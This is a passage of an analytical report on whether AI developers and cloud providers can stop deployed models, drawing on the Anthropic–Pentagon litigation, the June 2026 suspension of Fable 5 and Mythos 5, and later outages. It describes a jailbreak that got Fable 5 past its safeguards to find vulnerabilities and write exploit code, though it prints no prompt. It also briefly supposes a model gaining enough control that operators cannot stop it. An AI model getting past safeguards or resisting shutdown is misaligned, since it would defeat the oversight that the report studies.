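If Anthropic had decided on 27 February that Claude Gov was too dangerous to use, it would have had no technical means of withdrawing it, and the department was demanding that it continue the service. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, but Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to go on providing its services for up to six months. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national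 defense needs.

### Why the appeals court ruled the other way

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the department's designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The two judges in the majority based their decision on Anthropic's influence over future updates, not on any power over a running copy. When Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch, they answered that it shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes them. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already suggested that it didn't much matter whether the judges considered the model then in use or another one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*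 (2026).

A developer can't use that kind of influence for an emergency stop. If Anthropic trained the next Claude Gov to refuse certain work, the department could decline to install it and keep running the old one. This would put real pressure on the department over a year or two, as the old model fell behind, but would achieve nothing in the first hours after someone discovered a dangerous flaw.

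The courts could reach opposite results mainly because they applied different statutes. The California case involved a 2010 law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The Washington case involved a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. The Washington majority held that this definition doesn't require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law.

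The courts also had different evidence before them. Judge Lin called the record behind the March decisions slim. The appeals judges could also consider a later exchange. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

They were also more willing to defer to the department. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and that she and Katsas suggested its unpredictability and the government's distrust of the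 vendor might be reason enough to see a risk.

The courts disagreed on free speech, and the wording of the statutes doesn't explain why. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the majority in Washington found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

In her dissent, Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and took it to cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress hadn't meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

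On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change the court's interpretation of "manipulate", but it probably wouldn't change the technical findings, since neither court found that Anthropic could access a running copy.

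### A safety stop can look like sabotage

Anthropic defended itself by proving that it can't stop Claude Gov. That should alarm anyone worried about dangerous AI, because if the model turned out to have a serious flaw, Anthropic could only warn the department and ask it to act. The same fact gives an officer who uses Claude to sort intelligence during an operation a reason to trust the model.

If Anthropic added a link that let it refuse requests on the department's network, and promised to use it only if the model proved dangerous, the company would regard the link as a recall mechanism. But an officer using the model would have software that people outside the chain of command could block at any moment, perhaps on evidence they couldn't share. An enemy who broke into Anthropic's systems might also be able to use the link.

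Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued the customer's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the case. He objected that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. His objection concerned usage limits that Anthropic couldn't enforce technically, and it would apply much more strongly to a working off switch.

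Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a developer with such a switch would be easier to designate than Anthropic was, because the switch would exist to deny the product's function. Good intentions wouldn't be a defense, and the government wouldn't have to argue about how the company might train a future version. Under Henderson's reading, a stop that the developer disclosed would probably be acceptable, because nobody would be deceiving the customer.

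The AI Kill Switch Act would push developers the other way by requiring them to keep the technical ability to stop inference. If that duty applied to military networks, complying with it could expose a developer to legal risk under another law. A court might well treat a switch required by Congress differently from one a company chose to install, but it would help if lawmakers settled the point in advance.

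The department can stop Claude on its own machines, which makes the conflict smaller. Anthropic's warning would be enough if officials believed it and acted on it. A remote stop would add protection only if the customer ignored the warning, or if the model had gained enough control of the machines that its operators couldn't stop it. The customer would presumably welcome help if its operators had lost control, but it doesn't want the developer to be able to stop the model when it has chosen to ignore a warning.

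### How much of this applies to commercial clouds

Some of what the litigation established applies to any copy that another company runs. For example, a restriction in a contract doesn't block a request. AWS keeps model providers out of the Bedrock accounts that run their models, so Anthropic very probably can't shut Claude down there, just as it can't on the department's network.

Classified networks, however, are more isolated than commercial clouds. A developer would struggle to send a stop signal to a network with no ordinary internet connection, even if the customer wanted to receive it. Commercial clouds are online, so a cloud company could give the developer a way to make the cloud's systems refuse requests. Claude Gov's lack of such a link is therefore weak evidence about Google Cloud or OpenAI's models on Azure, and the companies haven't published enough to settle the matter. The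 findings don't apply where Anthropic runs the model itself, as it does in Microsoft's Foundry.

The monitoring also differs. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use, whereas the monitor on Claude Gov only records scores. Whoever operates the commercial safeguards could modify them to block all users. On a cloud-operated service, that may be the cloud company, in which case the developer would have to ask it to block access.

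In a small 2025 incident that falls between the two settings, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic fixed this by working with outside partners and the government, according to the evidence before the California court. A developer can evidently get a service changed after deployment when everyone involved wants the change, but this incident doesn't show whether it could do so if a partner objected.

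Nobody appears to have given comparable sworn evidence about Bedrock, Google Cloud or Azure. A lawsuit between a developer and a cloud company over a withdrawal would probably produce such evidence, but neither has much reason to sue while they depend on each other for revenue and computing capacity.

Commercial customers, such as the German companies wary of Claude on Azure, have a milder version of the department's worry. They can buy from a competitor but lack the department's power to designate a supplier a national security risk.

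## The worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer in the world because of a US government order. This is the only time Anthropic and its partners have had to stop a model on the commercial clouds, and nobody has testified about who can stop Claude there. No other developer appears to have withdrawn a leading model from its own service and from Amazon, Google and Microsoft together, so most of what outsiders know about how quickly this can be done comes from that evening.

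### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Fable 5 became available on cloud platforms on launch day. According to AWS (2026), AWS sold it through Bedrock and through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. *Claude Fable 5*, by Google vice president Gerstenhaber (2026), announced it for Google Cloud, and GitHub (2026) began adding it to Copilot.

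The rollout was still under way on 12 June, which probably made the suspension easier. AWS was opening access to accounts gradually, and at launch Bedrock offered Fable 5 in only two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. GitHub was also adding users gradually, and company administrators had to enable the model before employees could choose it. Few customers could have built much that depended on it in three days. After a year on sale, it would have been running in more regions, and more customers would have had reserved capacity and software that relied on it.

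### The warning came from a distributor

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior administration officials on Thursday 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

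People who read Amazon's report disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

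The government may have had other information. Nolan relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic told the site that the White House had never raised the matter.

Amazon's motives are unclear. It earned fees as one of the model's main distributors and was a major investor in Anthropic, which gave it reasons to keep quiet, but it also sells competing models and might have welcomed a rival's trouble. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

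AWS runs the Bedrock version of Fable 5 and could have blocked it on Thursday night without anybody's permission. Amazon was worried enough to call senior officials, but as far as the public record shows, AWS kept selling the model until Anthropic asked it to stop on Friday evening. Amazon may have thought that blocking the model on one cloud would achieve little while customers could still buy it elsewhere, or it may not have wanted to cut off its own customers over a finding that Anthropic disputed.

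### Anthropic refused a request, then obeyed an order

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow, according to Nolan.

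David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. The two accounts differ on how much officials explained, but in both, the government asked before imposing the controls and Anthropic did not comply. Fable 5 was still online when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm.

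The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but complied that evening.

A cloud company that received an urgent request from a developer to withdraw a model would be in roughly the same position as Anthropic at 1 pm. It would hear that the model was dangerous, ask for evidence and perhaps conclude that the caller was exaggerating. The government could then send Anthropic a binding letter, but a developer can't send one to a cloud company and must rely on whatever their contract allows.

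### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee.

Under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has often used company-specific letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described using export law against the mere use of an AI model as unprecedented.

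Commerce cited two legal provisions. Harvard Law Review found one of them, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a strange choice. That provision concerns military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce's letter covered foreigners of every nationality and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

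Harvard Law Review also identified a plausible defense for Anthropic, because the export rules exempt some software that is already widely available. That argument might work better for Fable 5's answers than for its weights, which Anthropic has never published.

Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department who in the administration would decide whether access could be restored, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

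### Why American customers lost access too

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans as well, explaining that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Location would not have reliably shown who counted as foreign under the order. A Canadian student in Boston did, but an American roommate using the same internet connection did not. The API posed a bigger problem because its customers are mostly companies whose software sends requests on behalf of people Anthropic never deals with. Blocking everyone was the only way Anthropic could be sure of complying that night.

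A narrower arrangement was possible with more time. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Operators who want to be able to stop a model for only some customers therefore need to identify those customers before an emergency.

Commerce addressed the letter to Anthropic alone. Mayer Brown warned that the action created uncertainty for cloud companies, and it isn't clear whether AWS or Google would themselves have broken the law by continuing to serve the models. Export law also penalizes companies that knowingly help someone else violate it, so both had a good legal reason not to take the risk.

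### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic, AWS and several resellers posted notices that night, and outage-tracking websites saved timestamped copies. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), contains the only published measurement of when service actually ended. All times in the table are Eastern.

| Time | Since the directive | Event |
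|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | 0 | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended both models |
| 9:01 pm | 3 h 40 min | Willison still has access to Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | Willison's test of Anthropic's API fails |
| 11:04 pm | 5 h 43 min | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
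| 11:53 pm | 6 h 32 min | GitLab reports that Fable 5 is unavailable |
| 3:22 am, 13 June | 10 h 1 min | GitLab reports that it has removed Fable 5 from its product |
| 4:25 am, 13 June | 11 h 4 min | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

Anthropic's 8:50 pm notice covered its app and its API, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The notice's title described the suspension as having already happened, but eleven minutes later Willison could still use Fable 5 in the app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

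Willison then ran a script that sent the API the message "hi" about once a minute. A request at 9:57 pm returned a greeting. The next one, at 9:59 pm, failed with an error message containing an instruction to use Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement. Someone had evidently written that message for the occasion, so Anthropic was revoking access by refusing requests that named the model.

His result is precise, but it covers only one customer's key. Operators usually roll out such a change to their servers in stages, so other customers may have lost Fable 5 earlier or later than he did. Axios reported that users had lost access by about 10 pm, which is consistent with his time.

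Anthropic began investigating errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm, and the errors lasted about twelve minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). A rush of former Fable users could have caused them, but IsDown lists ten other problems with Opus 4.8 between 29 May and 16 June, so the timing may well be a coincidence.

### How quickly AWS acted

AWS wrote at 9:26 pm that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) both preserve the notice with the same time. The wording fits what AWS's documentation implies about who controls Bedrock.

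AWS didn't announce when it received Anthropic's request or when Bedrock began refusing customers. Anthropic presumably made the request between 5:21 pm and 9:26 pm, so AWS may have posted its notice anywhere from minutes to nearly four hours later. Anthropic's own notice came more than an hour before Willison's access ended, and AWS's notice could also have come before Bedrock's block, or after it.

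Bedrock may have stopped before Anthropic's own API, since AWS posted its notice 33 minutes before Willison's key failed. In the invented example with four channels, the developer's own service closed first and its decision took no time, but Anthropic was probably slow to decide in June. According to Axios, Amodei and other Anthropic officials were still talking to the administration after they learned that it would impose the controls. Lawyers would also have needed to read the letter.

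Willison's last successful request came 4 hours and 36 minutes after the directive arrived, so the suspension took at least that long to complete. The maximum is not publicly known because nobody has published when the last channel closed.

### Resellers lost the model whether or not they acted

GitHub announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot, but didn't give a time. GitHub's cooperation was useful because Copilot gets Claude models from several hosts. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, also suspended Fable 5 for all users. It told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when the model would return.

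Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 at 11:04 pm, according to Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). Notion switched customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 so the agents could keep running.

GitLab, a platform for software developers, was less prepared. Pingoru's *Claude Fable is not available through GitLab.com* (2026) records that Fable 5 was still in GitLab's menu at 12:13 am, twenty minutes after the company announced that the model was unavailable. GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026) explains that users who chose it got an error because the upstream suspension had already cut it off. GitLab's staff didn't remove it from the product until 3:22 am, and the delay caused many error messages.

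Netlify, which hosts websites, posted its notice at 4:25 am, when its customers' requests were already failing. It marked the problem as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The later times in the table therefore mostly show when resellers noticed the suspension or closed their notices about it.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any of their providers were still sending traffic to the models through managed services or secondary platforms. It also suggested checking model aliases and fallback settings, since software might call Fable 5 under another name.

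### Google and Microsoft published no times

No public notice from Google about the suspension has turned up. Google announced Fable 5's arrival on 9 June in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) but didn't mention the model there again that month. Google Cloud's *Service Health*, the company's public incident history, lists no recent incident for its model catalogue or its online inference service. Google does publish planned withdrawals, and in July it gave customers six weeks' notice that it would shut down some of xAI's Grok models. It may have told Fable 5 customers about the suspension privately, since it also offers service notices specific to each account.

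Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a notice about Fable 5 on Foundry either. On 29 June, while the model was still suspended, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) found the contrast obvious.

Both clouds stopped serving the model at some point. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it would "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that access had ended on all three. Outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown took an hour or a day.

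Microsoft's silence matters less than Google's, because Anthropic still ran Claude on Foundry itself in mid-June, as it did the Claude Platform on AWS. Probably only Bedrock and the Google-managed version needed a cloud company to act, and of those two companies, only AWS left a public record. Most of the evidence that cloud companies can withdraw a model within hours when a developer asks therefore comes from a single AWS notice.

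### Running agents and stored weights

AWS had advertised Fable 5 for long tasks that it could work on without intervention. Some customers must have had such tasks running on Friday evening. None of the companies has published what happened to those tasks, or to batch jobs that an operator had already accepted.

There is no public information about the weights either. Bedrock had been offering Fable 5 from Stockholm, so AWS presumably had a copy in Sweden when the letter arrived. The letter required a licence for exports and transfers. It's unclear whether that requirement covered a copy already abroad, or whether AWS unloaded or deleted any copies.

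### The return on 1 July

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interferes more often with harmless programming work. The controls ended after 18 days, on 30 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

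Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own service on Wednesday 1 July. It promised to restore access on the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", and access on Bedrock returned the same day.

| Channel | When Fable 5 returned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | 1 July, by 2:50 am Eastern time on at least one route |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 July |
| Vercel's gateway | 1 July |
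| Notion | 1 July, by 6:08 pm Eastern time |
| Google Cloud | Soon afterwards; no date published |
| Microsoft Foundry | Soon afterwards; no date published |

The Bedrock time comes from a test by a customer, the Japanese IT company Classmethod, described in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Classmethod got an answer through the route that serves the United States, but the route that sends requests around the world returned errors. Bedrock's Mantle endpoint returned a message that the model did not exist, although AWS had offered Fable 5 there at launch.

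A single cloud can evidently have one route open while another is closed. AWS may also have closed its routes at different times on 12 June, and a customer who tested only one would not have noticed. Bedrock listed Fable 5 in five regions on 1 July, up from two on 10 June, so AWS either prepared the new regions while the model was suspended or set them up very quickly afterwards.

The date for Copilot comes from GitHub's own post, which TraeAI (2026) reproduces. The date for Vercel comes from *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), which also says that only the classifiers had changed, not the model.

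Some websites give other dates. Corsummit (2026) wrote that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with identity checks and nationality restrictions. Anthropic announced no such return, and AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, which checked the API every five minutes, still showed the model offline around 20 June.

### A stop that nobody resisted

The June suspension is good evidence that AWS can withdraw a model. AWS had to act on a Friday night without any known preparation. A future partner could hardly claim that withdrawing a model within hours was technically impossible.

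The June 2026 suspension is poor evidence that AWS has to withdraw a model when a developer asks. A government order backed Anthropic's request, and Amazon itself had reported the model as a danger. If AWS had refused, it would have been selling foreigners a product that its own chief executive had warned officials about the day before. AWS could also cite the order to any customer who demanded longer notice. It would therefore have had good reason to comply even if its contract with Anthropic didn't mention withdrawal.

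A harder case would be one in which the developer is alarmed and a cloud company isn't. The dispute over Amazon's report shows how this could happen. Capable security researchers at Amazon and Anthropic looked at the same prompts and answers, but Amazon thought the result serious enough to take to senior officials, while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work. In a future case, a cloud company's experts could just as sincerely tell their managers that a worried developer was overreacting.

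Without a government order, such a disagreement might last for days. The White House put more pressure on Anthropic than any developer could put on Amazon or Microsoft, yet Anthropic resisted the request from Friday morning until 5:21 pm, when complying became a legal duty.

The June suspension may make a stop look slower than it needs to be. Anthropic believed that the order was a mistake and that nobody was in danger. A developer that had discovered a real attack in progress wouldn't have spent the early evening negotiating, and its partners would probably have moved faster too. The 4 hours and 38 minutes before Willison's access ended include an unknown amount of argument and legal reading, so they shouldn't be taken as the time the engineering requires.

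The June case also provides no evidence about models that resist being stopped. Fable 5 took no part in the dispute, and Anthropic successfully blocked access by changing a rule outside the model.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. How much it adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools.
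2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

Anthropic also promised to start emergency measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock. A shared scale could shorten arguments like the one that took up most of 12 June, because the companies would at least be scoring the same things. The published proposal covers how developers should respond, but it doesn't commit a cloud company to withdrawing a model that scores badly.

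Reactions abroad may make the next worldwide suspension more difficult. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was suspended, according to Nolan. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a wake-up call for a nation that others could unplug overnight. Several European politicians want AI that their own countries control. If they therefore insist on copies of leading models run by local operators, a developer will have to persuade more partners to stop a model, some of them in countries where a letter from the US Commerce Department has much less influence.

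## What smaller incidents show about speed and coordination

The June suspension is a single case that followed a government order. Ordinary faults and policy changes are far more common, and some test part of what an emergency stop would need. The companies had less reason to hurry in these cases than they would if a model were dangerous, so their response times are a poor guide to how fast they could act.

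### A repair that took two weeks

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains them in more technical detail than the company usually gives. Anthropic was then selling Claude through its own API and through Bedrock and Vertex AI, and the model ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

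Only one of the faults reached the partners' clouds. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts, and a routing error sent some ordinary requests to the servers meant for that version. The error appeared on the three platforms at different times, and the repair also finished at different times.

| Platform | Misrouting began | Highest share of Sonnet 4 requests affected | Repair complete |
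|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 5 August | 16%, in one hour on 31 August | 16 September |
| Vertex AI | 27 August | Less than 0.0004% | 16 September |
| Bedrock | 12 August | 0.18% | 18 September |

Anthropic first deployed the repair on 4 September. It finished the rollout on its own service and Google's 12 days later, and on Bedrock two days after that, so most of the delay for AWS's customers had nothing to do with AWS. Anthropic published the post-mortem on 17 September, a day before the completion date it gives for Bedrock, so that date was presumably a forecast or a later edit.

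Anthropic uses "we" to describe the rollout on all three platforms and doesn't say what AWS or Google did. Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's machines, so AWS probably had to install the repair there itself. If so, the two companies have a working routine for changing Claude on Bedrock, which would help in an emergency, although its only observed use was for a change both companies wanted.

The share of requests affected also understates the share of users affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted, even though misrouting affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour. Similarly, if a block on a withdrawn model missed a few percent of requests, a much larger share of users could still get an occasional answer from it.

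Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) marked the routing fault as resolved on 9 September, a week before the fix finished rolling out on Anthropic's own service and nine days before it finished on Bedrock. The entry listed only Anthropic's own products as affected. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic announced the suspension of Fable 5 more than an hour before one customer's access ended. Anyone checking whether a withdrawal is complete should test each channel rather than rely on the developer's notice.

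### Why a refusal is faster than a repair

The routing repair took 12 days on Anthropic's own service, about sixty times as long as it took in June to cut off Willison's access after the government's letter. The repair took longer partly because it was less urgent, but also because repairing a service is harder than cutting off access.

A repaired model still has to give good answers. Each type of chip needs its own adjustments, and Anthropic wants customers to get the same quality on every chip. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points out that any infrastructure change therefore has to pass tests on every platform and configuration. Engineers also release a change to a small group of users first, in case it breaks something. Refusing requests for a withdrawn model requires much less testing and staging. A rule can reject a request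 based on the model it names, before any chip starts work, and testers only have to confirm that no answer comes back.

A repair exposed one of the other two faults. Claude chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for TPUs sometimes lost the most probable choice, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it removed the workaround and shipped new code that it believed fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Once the workaround was gone, the same prompt could work one time and fail the next.

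That fault didn't reach Bedrock or Vertex AI, and neither did the remaining one, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Changes to Anthropic's own servers evidently don't pass automatically to its partners. This protected the partners' customers from two bad changes, but it also means that a block on Anthropic's servers wouldn't automatically reach the partners.

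Anthropic removed the faulty code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but not from Opus 3 until 12 September, because it only later connected users' complaints about Opus 3 with the same bug. A developer in an emergency could likewise withdraw one model and find out a week later that another has the same flaw.

Finding the routing fault took longer than distributing the repair. Thirty days passed between the fault's first appearance and the first deployment of a fix. The search was slow because early complaints looked like the usual ones, symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The formula for a simultaneous stop omits this search time because it starts when the developer decides to act. The search could well take longer on a cloud that keeps customers' content from the developer.

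This matters when a partner suggests repairing a dangerous model instead of withdrawing it. The partner would keep its sales, but customers could still use the flawed version until the repair reached every server. Some safeguards sit outside the model and may spread faster than the routing repair did. It is still safer to refuse requests first and repair afterwards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

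Platforms set their own dates for retiring a model when nothing is urgent. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* gives 14 October 2026 as the model's last day on Bedrock, under AWS's lifecycle policy.

### Copilot failed when its supplier failed

Between 16 July and 24 August 2026, Fable 5 failed in GitHub Copilot at least six times because of problems at what GitHub calls an "upstream model provider". Unlike in June, GitHub had not chosen to withdraw the model, but its users still got errors.

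| Date | Duration | Highest failure rate for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 4 h 31 min | 30.85% |
| 29 July | 2 h 6 min | 21% |
| 30 July | 1 h 5 min | Not given at the time |
| 1 August | 41 min | Not given at the time |
| 13 August | 1 h 3 min | Not given at the time |
| 24 August | 46 min | Not given at the time |

The figures for the two longest incidents come from GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) and *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026). For 30 July, GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) gives only the times, as does the notice GitHub posted on 1 August. Pingoru (2026) preserves the 13 August notice, and Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Fable 5 due to upstream provider* (2026) preserves the 24 August notice.

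As with GitLab in June, the failure reached users without the reseller's consent. But these failures were partial, so they did little to stop people from using the model. At the worst moment on 16 July, about 69% of requests to Fable 5 still succeeded, and the average failure rate over the whole incident was 1.4%. Software often retries a failed request. If each attempt had a 30.85% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three of three attempts would fail only about 3% of the time, and an agent that retried twice would have kept working with hardly a pause.

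The source of a failure may also be a host other than the developer. GitHub now lists AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud as hosts of Copilot's Claude models, including Fable 5, but its incident notices don't name the host that failed. In March, the list included Microsoft Foundry but not AWS, so an Anthropic engineer working from it would have missed Bedrock, AWS's model platform.

The failure on 30 March 2026 certainly came from a cloud company. AssemblyAI runs a gateway that passes requests to several companies' models, and its *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) attributes errors in that gateway to a fault in AWS's Bedrock. AssemblyAI worked with AWS's staff and waited for the service to recover.

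Outages also give resellers a reason to find second sources. After the incident of 29 July, GitHub wrote that it was adding "endpoint redundancy", meaning another address to use when one fails. During an incident on 27 August that lasted 2 hours and 8 minutes, more than half of Copilot's requests to another model, Kimi K3, were failing at the peak. GitHub (2026) is now looking into backup capacity for that model as well. These plans are sensible for keeping customers online, but they also make a model harder to withdraw from Copilot.

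Using a different model as a backup doesn't cause this problem. During the Fable 5 incidents, GitHub advised users to pick another model or the "Auto" setting, which chooses one for them. A customer whose software switches from Fable 5 to Opus loses little when Fable 5 is withdrawn, so it has less reason to look for another supplier of Fable 5. Developers and cloud providers could encourage this kind of backup without making a stop less effective.

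GitHub's notices also show how late a reseller may react. On 16 July the errors began at 17:33 UTC, but GitHub posted its first public notice at 21:05, more than three and a half hours later. On 29 July the first notice came after 22 minutes. GitHub would probably have noticed a real withdrawal sooner, because a small rise in errors is easier to miss than the refusal of every request. Still, a developer that needs a reseller's help should telephone it, since the reseller might take hours to notice the problem from its error logs.

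### Keeping out some customers and not others

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are controlled from China or another place where it isn't sold, even if they are based elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any entity more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies with headquarters in those places. A software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent, for example, lost its right to use Claude.

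Anthropic's announcement didn't mention Bedrock, Vertex AI or any other cloud. According to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times, the ban covers customers who use Claude through cloud services as well as direct customers. A year earlier, in 2024, Reuters found that Amazon had been promoting Claude to Chinese clients, including at a conference in Shanghai. Consistent with the later ban, an AWS spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic's licence bound Bedrock customers and prohibited access in China through either company's API. After Reuters asked about it, Amazon added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts and removed several promotional ones.

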